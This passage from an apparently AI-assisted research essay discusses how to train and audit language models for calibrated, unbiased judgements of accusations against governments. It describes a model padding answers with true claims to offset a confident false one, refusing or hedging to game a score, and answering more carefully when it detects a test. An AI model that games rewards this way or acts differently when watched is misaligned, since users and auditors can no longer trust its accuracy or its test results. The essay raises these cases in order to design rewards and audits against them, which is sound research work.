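*Forecasting questions* are also plentiful, and their labels usually don't depend on anyone's opinion of the country concerned. Chandak and colleagues used AI to turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 questions, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. They rewarded an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model for accuracy and calibrated confidence. Its calibration improved on forecasts and on several unrelated tests.

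*Do Your Own Research* (2026) filters out easy questions by using only betting-market questions where the market price implied a chance between 10% and 90%. *FutureWorld* (2026) asks questions that are still unresolved and rewards the model once the outcomes are known, so the answers can't already be in the data.

Forecasting a public event is different from judging a secret one. The answer to "Will the ministry confirm the minister's execution by June?" is "no" if he is alive, and also if he is dead and the ministry stays silent. A model trained on many questions like this could learn to assume that an event didn't happen if nobody announced it.

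Training questions also reflect their sources. Chandak and colleagues drew theirs from five outlets that publish in English (Forbes, CNN, Hindustan Times, Deutsche Welle and the Irish Times), and noted that Reuters and the Associated Press block the collection of their articles. Betting markets have too many questions about US politics. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) also warns that training on outcomes for too long can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%.

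A sensible mix would use component claims and forecasts for most of the training, panels for questions of interpretation, and settled claims mainly as a test. The training set should include both true and false claims about every country it covers. If all its accusations against China were false and all those against the United States were true, the model could earn a high reward by using only the country's name.

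### Confidence in a long answer

RLCR scores a single answer and a single confidence number, but the 124-word answer about social credit makes about a dozen claims and gives no probabilities. To train a model on such answers, a developer needs software that separates the claims, estimates how confident each would sound to a reader, and compares that confidence with the claim's label.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes one way to make the estimate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed phrases that express different levels of confidence, up to "without a doubt". Three small models then rated how confident sentences containing each phrase sounded, giving up to 180 ratings per phrase. Each phrase therefore gets a range instead of a single number, which is more realistic. According to *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), readers could reasonably take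 "I believe the answer is apple" to mean 30% or 70%. Because models gave the ratings, a developer should check them against ratings from human readers in each language the assistant uses.

Averaging the score over all the claims in an answer lets a model offset a confident false claim by adding true ones. A false claim stated with 95% confidence has a squared gap of 0.90. If the model adds nine true claims that it is certain of, the average falls to 0.09. Training could therefore reward padding an answer or leaving out the difficult claim. To prevent both, the developer can decide in advance which component claims the answer must cover, score only those, and treat an omission as a failure. For social credit, the required claims would cover whether a national score exists, what the court blacklist does, and whether critics have been on it.

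### Swapping the country or the language

*Consistency training* teaches a model to behave the same way when an irrelevant part of the prompt changes. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the developer takes the model's own answer to a plain question and trains the model to give the same answer when the prompt also contains, for example, the user's opinion. The developer doesn't need to know the correct answer, which makes the method attractive for contested claims. To reduce country bias, the developer would change the country's name and keep the evidence the same.

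Training a model to answer consistently across countries doesn't by itself make it accurate, since a model that gives every accusation a 95% probability is perfectly consistent. Developers still have to choose which answer the model should copy. If it overrates weakly supported accusations against China, training it to copy its answer about China would make it overrate such accusations against every country. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, found that consistency training made already sycophantic models more sycophantic. The model's answer about an unnamed "Country A" is a safer target, and a label based on a document or a later outcome is better still.

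Swapping the country in a claim is valid only if the evidence stays the same. A report that the state has executed a minister is more believable about North Korea than about Norway, which has no death penalty. A month without confirmation is also weaker evidence against a report in a country where reporters can't work freely. Documented facts can't be swapped at all. Chinese courts stop people who default on judgments from flying, and replacing "Chinese" with "French" would make that statement false. Training a model to answer all these pairs identically would teach it to ignore evidence.

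A developer can avoid this by putting the relevant evidence in the prompt, including the country's record, and varying the country's name and record separately. The table shows this method applied to the report about the deputy trade minister, using Karvelia and a second invented country, Ostrany.

| Country | State has executed 10% of officials who vanished | State has executed 1% |
|---|---|---|
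| Karvelia | 25% | 3% |
| Ostrany | 25% | 3% |

Training should reward a model for changing its answer when a country's record changes and for keeping it the same when only the country's name changes. Real countries are harder to use in training examples because a model may reasonably draw on knowledge that isn't in the prompt, so they work best in pairs with similar records on the subject of the claim.

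When training swaps the language of a question, the developer should supply the same documents with both versions. The English and Chinese answers should give the same probabilities, though their tone and explanations may differ. If the model searched separately in each language, it could find different evidence, and training it to answer identically would teach it to disregard what it found. The training also has to cover several languages. Bladon and Bent found that Mistral's model favoured France when asked in French but not when asked in English.

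Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the closest political test in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. They paired subjects from the American left and right, such as Obama and Reagan, and asked models to argue for and against each. They then trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on about 1,000 prompts, using one reward for balanced tone and another for helpfulness. When each reward was used alone, the tone reward led to hedging and refusals, and the helpfulness reward led the model to adopt whatever position the prompt asked for.

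With both rewards, the model's score for even tone rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and its score for helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1%. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% and 76.3%. (GPT-5.5 was also the judge.)

Neither score measures whether an answer is true. The tone reward was highest for answers midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample, which is reasonable for essays about two presidents. If the two samples were Beijing's and Washington's accounts of a factual dispute, the same reward would favour an answer halfway between them even if one was false.

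### Side effects

A model can improve on the measure a developer is watching and get worse in other ways.

| Side effect | Possible cause | How it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Blanket hedging | A reward for balance, or a heavy penalty for overconfidence | Most probabilities fall near the average, and the national score becomes "unlikely" instead of false |
| Refusal | A reward that makes silence cheaper than an error | Accuracy rises on the questions the model answers, but it answers fewer, perhaps mainly about certain countries |
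| Lost responsiveness | Training to ignore users' hints | The probability stays the same after decisive new evidence |
| Forgetting | Extra training on a narrow set of examples | Accuracy falls on unrelated subjects |

Developers may want to penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, because a false accusation against a government can do serious harm. Tan and colleagues show that a reward can do this and still give a model the highest expected score for stating its true confidence. But one such reward lowered a small model's accuracy on the easier questions in a mathematics set from 53% to 33%.

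Small details of the scoring can encourage refusal. One version of the reward in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) penalizes a missing forecast by 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%, so a model with no idea of the answer would lose nothing by not answering. A stricter version penalizes a missing forecast by 1, the same as a forecast that is certain and wrong.

Forgetting occurred in the RLCR experiments. When Damani and colleagues first trained the mathematics model on 500 written examples, its calibration error on other subjects fell from 25 points to 18, but its accuracy on those subjects also fell, from 50.9% to 43.8%.

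The best evidence on lost responsiveness comes from Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained two small models with four kinds of consistency training to resist hints such as "I believe the answer is B". All four reduced the influence of right hints about as much as that of wrong ones. The models could satisfy the training by ignoring hints, and about 80% of the hints in the training questions were wrong.

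A bare hint is weak evidence, so ignoring it may be reasonable. But a model trained to ignore hints may also ignore good evidence, as did one of the Llama models that Ma and colleagues trained to withstand pressure. In the cable example, such a model would stay at 20% after the user linked to the ship's track, when it should move to about 67%. Some training examples should therefore include new evidence that ought to change the answer.

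Gupta and colleagues also found that the training worked best when the hint came before the answer options, as it had in the training prompts. When the hint came at the end of the prompt, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of its effect. A model trained on prompts that name the country in the first sentence might likewise stay biased when the name comes last, so the developer should vary where the name appears.

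### What has been tested on political claims

| Method | What researchers tested it on |
|---|---|
| RLCR | Trivia, science, common-sense questions and mathematics |
| Entropy-based targets | Trivia and mathematics |
| Lists of several answers | Trivia, medical diagnosis and programming |
| Consistency training against hints | Multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and reasoning |
| Forecasting | Public events, including political ones |
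| Consistency across paired political topics | American politics, scored for tone and helpfulness |

None of these experiments trained a model to judge contested accusations against governments. No published study seems to have used document-based component claims, settled accusations or expert panels for that purpose. There also seems to be no published test of whether country-swap training makes a model's factual answers more accurate.

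A small experiment could begin to fill this gap. A developer could use RLCR to train one copy of a model on trivia and another on the same trivia plus component claims about a dozen governments, with some of the documents hidden. Both copies would then estimate the probability that each accusation in a test set was true, using only accusations settled after their training data ended. If the trivia-only copy did just as well, developers could improve calibration on political claims without collecting political labels.

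## Auditing answers in both directions

A developer that trains a model to judge accusations against governments needs to check whether the training worked. Existing chatbot audits are little help because they mostly test for one kind of mistake. The audits by NPR and by Lin and Blachez used only false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their supporters. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) tested four open models in Ukrainian, Russian and English on ten contested wartime narratives, including denials of the atrocities at Bucha. In all of these tests, a model does well by rejecting the rival government's story.

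Suppose three models answer from habit and never look at the evidence.

| The model's habit | False claims that favour China | False claims that damage China | True claims that damage China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes only what makes China look bad | All right | All wrong | All right |
| Believes only what makes China look good | All wrong | All right | All wrong |
| Rejects every claim | All right | All right | All wrong |

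An audit of pro-China falsehoods covers only the first column, where a model that affirms every accusation against China gets full marks. That is enough to measure how well foreign propaganda works on chatbots, which was the auditors' aim. But a good result is not evidence that a chatbot would correct the story about China's national score.

There seems to be no published audit of whether chatbots repeat false or exaggerated claims that damage a rival state. The closest is *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026), which asked 17 models to write social media posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed sources. It also included 50 claims critical of China as a control. DeepSeek V4 Flash promoted 96% of harmless political claims but only 18% of those critical of China, while Claude Opus 5 promoted 70% of the harmless claims and 83% of the critical ones.

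All 50 criticisms, such as those of the mass detention of Uyghurs, are well founded. The control can therefore show whether a model suppresses true accusations, but not whether it accepts false ones. Quelle and colleagues take Opus's figures as a sign that it doesn't filter criticism of China. They are probably right, but a model too ready to believe such criticism would produce the same figures.

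*LLMs as information warriors?* (2024) came closer to a two-way test by asking chatbots whether Ukrainian soldiers commit more war crimes than Russian soldiers, and then the reverse, but its main subject was Russian disinformation. Chang, Weener and colleagues included damaging rumours about world leaders in their experiment, but they told the models what attitude to take.

Suitable claims are easy to find. *Too Little, Too Late* (2025) sorted 500 tweets containing misinformation about the war in Ukraine and found that 90 were anti-Russia, 94 were pro-Ukraine, and only 18 were pro-Russia; others were anti-Ukraine. Because the study started from published fact-checks, these figures show that fact-checkers have already examined many false claims that damage Russia, but not what share of all wartime misinformation each kind makes up.

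### What the AI companies test

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish tests of political bias, mainly on American politics. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics drawn from US party platforms and cultural disputes. The five questions on each topic range from an angry liberal one to an angry conservative one. GPT-5 grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side where several are legitimate, and refusing without a good reason.

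Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI's older models scored 0.138 at worst, and its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because few people ask slanted political questions, so it doesn't show how often the answers to such questions are biased.

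Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives, on 150 topics. A Claude model grades whether the answers in each pair are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the model refused. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic still uses the same number of pairs and topics. Its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Scores this close to 100% leave little room to tell newer models apart.

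These tests don't transfer directly to claims about rival states, because neither was built to check whether an answer is true. A model that argues equally well for both parties' health policies has done what the user asked, but it would mislead a user who asked whether a national social credit score exists if it gave equally good arguments for and against.

Left-right tests also rely on pairs that roughly mirror each other, and documented facts about governments, such as the Chinese courts' travel restrictions, rarely come in such pairs. There are also more than two sides, so a model can be fair to China and unfair to Iran, which no single left-right scale would show. OpenAI left out web search when it ran its test, though answers about viral stories often depend on searching.

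The companies' methods are still useful. An audit of claims about rival states can borrow OpenAI's graded wordings and Anthropic's separate count of refusals.

### Building the claim bank

A *claim bank* is a collection of test claims, each stored with the evidence for it. Suppose a university team in the United States wants to compare how models treat claims about China, Russia, India and the United States. It might collect 110 claims about each country.

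| Claims about each country | Number | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Damaging and unresolved | 60 | Comparing the model with a panel |
| Damaging and settled: false, exaggerated, or true but denied | 30 | Comparing the model with what happened |
| Flattering, half true and half false | 20 | Telling dislike of a country from general credulity |

The last group is included because a model that overrates accusations against China may overrate everything. If it also overrates flattering claims about China, it is credulous, but if it underrates them, it is probably biased against China. Auditors need to split the exaggerated claims into parts that are each true or false before scoring them.

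The team should publish its rule for choosing claims before it starts, for example "the most widely shared accusations against each government each month". Otherwise it could pick accusations that make a model look good or bad. It should also search for claims on both sides of each rivalry, as Lim and Röttger did when they took their issues from American news articles about China and Chinese ones about the United States.

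Most of the claims should be recent, so that models can't recall the outcome. Quelle and colleagues draw 50 new claims a week from about a million articles and posts, but they monitor only outlets and accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran. A two-way audit would also have to monitor rumours about those countries.

The claims about different countries should be about equally hard to judge. If most of the claims about China came from anonymous websites and most of those about the United States came from court documents, a model that was bad at handling rumours could look biased against China. The team can match claims by the number of independent sources and by how long each has circulated. It can also add a few reports that differ only in the name of an invented country. Salnikov and colleagues included a similar test that swapped the participants in real historical disputes.

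### Setting the reference answers

For a settled claim, the team can compare the models' answers with what turned out to be true. For an unresolved claim, it needs estimates from a mixed panel like the one described for training. The panel should finish before anyone sees the models' answers, so the answers can't influence it. The team can then publish a digital fingerprint of the estimates file, which would let others detect any later change without seeing the estimates.

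The panel and the model should have the same evidence. If the model can't search, the team can put the documents in the prompt. Some unresolved claims will be settled after the audit. The team can then score the model's original answers against the outcome, which the model could not have looked up.

Existing benchmarks show why it matters who sets the reference answers. In *CANDY* (2025), a benchmark for checking Chinese misinformation, one example's answer is attributed to the China Internet Joint Rumor Debunking Platform, an official Chinese site. Quelle and colleagues had GPT-5 mini check claims using only a list of mainstream news outlets and fact-checkers. Both sources may be right about most rumours. But a benchmark shouldn't rely on an official Chinese site to judge an accusation against Beijing, or on outlets drawn mostly from one side of a dispute to judge claims about it.

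*Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) uses prediction markets, where people bet on future events, to measure models' bias on strategic questions. Market prices could replace the panel for claims that a public event will settle. They don't work for secret operations, because nobody can pay out a bet while the operation remains secret.

### Asking the questions

The team should ask about each claim in three ways. For the petition against Taiwan's president, the neutral question is "Did eight million people sign it?", the question leading towards the claim is "Why did eight million people sign it?", and the question leading away from it is "Why did Beijing make up the petition?" The NPR and NewsGuard audits used only the first two kinds for ordinary users. Lin and Blachez's third kind of prompt imitates someone trying to produce propaganda. Leading away from the claim matters most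 when an accusation is true, because it can show whether a model drops the accusation when the user sounds sceptical. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) also frames its questions in two ways, in two languages, but it scores the models' stance, not their accuracy.

Auditors should ask each question in English, in the main language of the country concerned, and in a language from outside the dispute, and a second translator should check that the versions match. For claims about the United States, where the first two languages would both be English, the second could be Chinese or Russian.

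The team should also run every question both with and without web search. It should record whether the model searched and which pages it opened, since a chatbot with web access doesn't always use it. In 2026, Anthropic ran more than 600 prompts about the US midterms to see whether they triggered a search.

Repeated runs show how much a model's answers vary by chance. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers had 160 ChatGPT users ask their own accounts the same election questions, twice with the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. The difference between the two answers without memory gave them a baseline. Answers with and without memory differed in partisan slant by slightly more than this, about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale. An audit of answers about rival states needs the same kind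 of baseline, because without one it may attribute chance variation to the country or the language.

The model should first answer in its own words, as it would for a user. The team can then ask it for a probability in a separate conversation. Half of these runs can also ask for reasons, because Chupilkin found that asking for reasons can change a model's judgement.

Testing 440 claims in three wordings and three languages, with search on and off and three runs of each combination, requires 23,760 written answers from every model. NewsGuard typed its questions by hand for the NPR test, but the team would need software to send this many.

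### The scores

The audit needs three scores. The Brier score on settled claims measures how good the model's judgement is, but not the direction of its errors, because squaring removes the sign. The other two scores use the panel's estimates and keep the sign.

signed error = average of (model's probability − panel's probability)

gap = signed error for one country − signed error for another

The *signed error* applies to unresolved claims. A positive value on damaging claims means the model rates accusations as more credible than the panel does.

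Here is an invented example with four claims about each country. To keep it simple, the panel gave the same four probabilities for both.

| Panel's probability | Model, claims damaging to China | Model, claims damaging to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| **Signed error** | **+0.15** | **+0.02** |

Compared with the panel, the model overrates accusations against China by 15 percentage points and accusations against the United States by 2, a gap of 13 percentage points.

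Subtracting one country's error from the other's removes any mistake the panel makes equally about both. If the panel was 0.05 too sceptical about every claim, both signed errors would be 0.05 too high, but the gap would still be 0.13. Subtraction doesn't remove a bias about only one country. If the panel had underrated accusations against China by 0.13 and judged those against the United States correctly, a model that treated both countries alike would show the same gap. The team should recalculate the gap leaving out the panel members from each country in turn. If the gap disappears or changes direction, the experts disagree with each other, and the audit hasn't shown that the model is biased.

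Large mistakes in opposite directions, such as +0.4 on one claim and −0.4 on another, can also cancel out and leave a signed error near zero, so the team should report the average size of the errors as well.

Refusals need their own count for each country. Treating a refusal as a probability of 0.5 would give the model credit for a judgement it never made, and leaving refusals out would raise the score of a model that refuses the claims it would have got wrong. In their August audit of Chinese chatbots, Lin and Blachez counted refusals as failures to debunk. That makes sense when every claim is false, but in a two-way audit it would confuse refusing to answer with believing the claim.

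### Why the number of claims matters

An audit with hundreds of answers can still have a small effective sample size. In July, Lin and Blachez collected 220 answers to ordinary questions in each language, 22 for each claim. Chatbots that find the same pages tend to make the same mistakes, so 22 answers about one petition provide much less information than answers about 22 different stories. A standard formula estimates how many independent answers would provide the same information as those 22.

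effective sample = answers ÷ [1 + (answers per claim − 1) × correlation]

The correlation measures how similar the answers about one claim are. At 0, they are no more alike than answers about different claims, and at 1 they are all the same. Lin and Blachez don't report it. If it is 0.3, the effective sample is 220 ÷ (1 + 21 × 0.3) = 220 ÷ 7.3, or about 30.

The next table applies this to the 24% failure rate they found in English. The margin is the usual 95% range, which is only approximate with so few claims.

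| Claims | Answers per claim | Total answers | Effective sample | Margin around 24% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 220 | 30 | ±15 points |
| 10 | 220 | 2,200 | 33 | ±15 points |
| 110 | 2 | 220 | 169 | ±6 points |
| 100 | 22 | 2,200 | 301 | ±5 points |

Spreading the original 220 answers over 110 claims cuts the margin of error by more than half, while collecting ten times as many answers about the same ten claims barely narrows it. The wide margin matters for estimating how chatbots handle pro-China falsehoods in general. The comparison between English and Mandarin is more reliable than either figure alone, because both used the same claims and some of the differences between claims cancel out. Quelle and colleagues already report margins that allow for this kind of clustering.

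The same limit applies to the gap of 0.13. Suppose a model's signed error varies from claim to claim with a standard deviation of 0.25. With ten unresolved claims per country, the margin on the gap is ±0.22, so 0.13 could easily be due to chance. With 60 per country, the margin is ±0.09, and the audit has about an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.13. This is why the claim bank has 60 unresolved accusations for each country.

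### Biased graders

Auditors have to grade each written answer on how likely it makes the claim sound. With thousands of answers, they will usually use another language model, which may share the bias against China and Russia that Chupilkin found in American models. That model might classify the same cautious sentence as an accusation when it is about China and as a denial when it is about the United States.

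The grader should therefore estimate only the probability the answer conveys, and should not judge whether the claim is true or the answer is fair. The team can replace the country's name with "Country A" before grading. This won't always hide the country, since an answer that mentions Xinhua or the Supreme People's Court is plainly about China.

Adding a grader from another company also helps. The Princeton researchers used judges from Anthropic and OpenAI, both blind to which answers were personalised. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. But agreement between models can come from a shared bias. In *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, all four models framed the war between Russia and Ukraine in the same direction on every measure, for example by mentioning Russia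 more often and usually naming it first.

According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two companies' graders disagreed in some cases because GPT-5 rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A grader with this weakness could give an evasive answer about the Xinjiang camps the same mark as a careful statement of uncertainty.

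The best check on a grader is a sample that people have graded. Lim and Röttger had people label 500 answers, half in each language, then tried six models as graders and chose the one that matched the people best. Quelle and colleagues' grader agreed with human labels on its main measure 92.3% of the time. That is a good rate, but the errors could matter if most of them concerned one country. If a grader scored answers about China as 0.05 more accusing than they were, that error would account for more than a third of a gap of 0.13. The team should report the grader's errors separately for each country and language.

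Another option is to ask ordinary users. The political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors measured political slant by how users perceived it, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Perceived slant is a poor test of accuracy, since someone who believes in the national score might see a correct answer as pro-Chinese. It would be better to ask readers from several countries how likely the answer makes the claim sound, and to check the AI grader against their ratings.

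### Recognised tests and leaked claims

A model may detect that it is being tested and answer more carefully than it would for a user. Hundreds of tidy questions in the same format make a test easy to detect. Auditors can reword some of the questions to look like real messages, with typos and unrelated requests, and check whether the scores change.

An audit should also test the products people use, because the setup can change the answers. In Anthropic's system card, Claude Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to a test of harmful requests 94.67% of the time without a system prompt and 99.53% of the time on Claude's own website, which adds one. The Princeton researchers tested people's existing accounts and found that personalised answers leaned slightly towards the user's own party. A chatbot's memory might likewise tilt answers about China differently for users in Beijing and Washington, and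 an audit that uses only new accounts would miss this.

Developers can fix the answers that failed an audit without improving how their systems answer other questions. After NPR shared the failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing an AI summary for them, and Google said it had already updated some of its responses. These changes may help people who type those exact questions, but they would also raise the scores in a repeat of the test, even if the search engines handled new stories no better. Published fact-checks can have a similar effect once they enter a model's training data.

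This is a good reason to keep the claims secret, but secrecy stops other people from checking the audit. NewsGuard's database of false claims, for example, is proprietary, as Lawfare notes. The team could publish each claim after using it once, along with the prompts, the answers and the panel's estimates, and replace it with a new one. It could let an independent reviewer see the claims still in use. It could also include a few published claims in the next round. If models did better on those than on new claims of similar difficulty, that would suggest that developers had corrected individual answers.

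### Who could run it

Everyone with the money and skill to run such an audit has some interest in the result. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic published its political bias test while the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI", and that Anthropic's latest model matched or beat its competitors on the test. Quelle and colleagues have email addresses at pattrn.ai, whose monitoring system supplies the claims they test. NewsGuard sells ratings and a rival chatbot. These interests don't make the results wrong, but they gave each group a reason to choose its particular test.

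Governments are poorly placed to judge accusations against themselves and their rivals, and they would also use an audit's results politically. Beijing would quote a finding that American chatbots too often present accusations against China as true, and Washington would quote the opposite finding about Chinese chatbots. Publishing the results for every country, in both directions, makes such selective quotation easier to spot.

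The best auditor is probably a group of universities in several countries, including some outside the main rivalries, with funding from more than one government or foundation. The group should assign different people to each of three tasks: choosing the claims, estimating the probabilities and grading the answers. It should publish its plan beforehand and commit to releasing the results whatever they are. It should also let Chinese and Russian specialists contribute anonymously.

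AI companies could run the same test privately before each release, as Anthropic does with its paired requests. Only they can check it against the questions people really ask, as OpenAI did when it applied its grader to a sample of ChatGPT's traffic. But outsiders should choose the claims and publish the comparison between companies.

NPR and NewsGuard could run a smaller version sooner by adding 15 false accusations against Russia, China and Iran to their 15 false stories from those governments, and putting all 30 to the same chatbots. They would also need some true accusations, because otherwise a chatbot that rejected every claim would get a perfect score. A test this small couldn't measure a gap of 0.13, but it would reveal a chatbot that accepted nearly every accusation against China.
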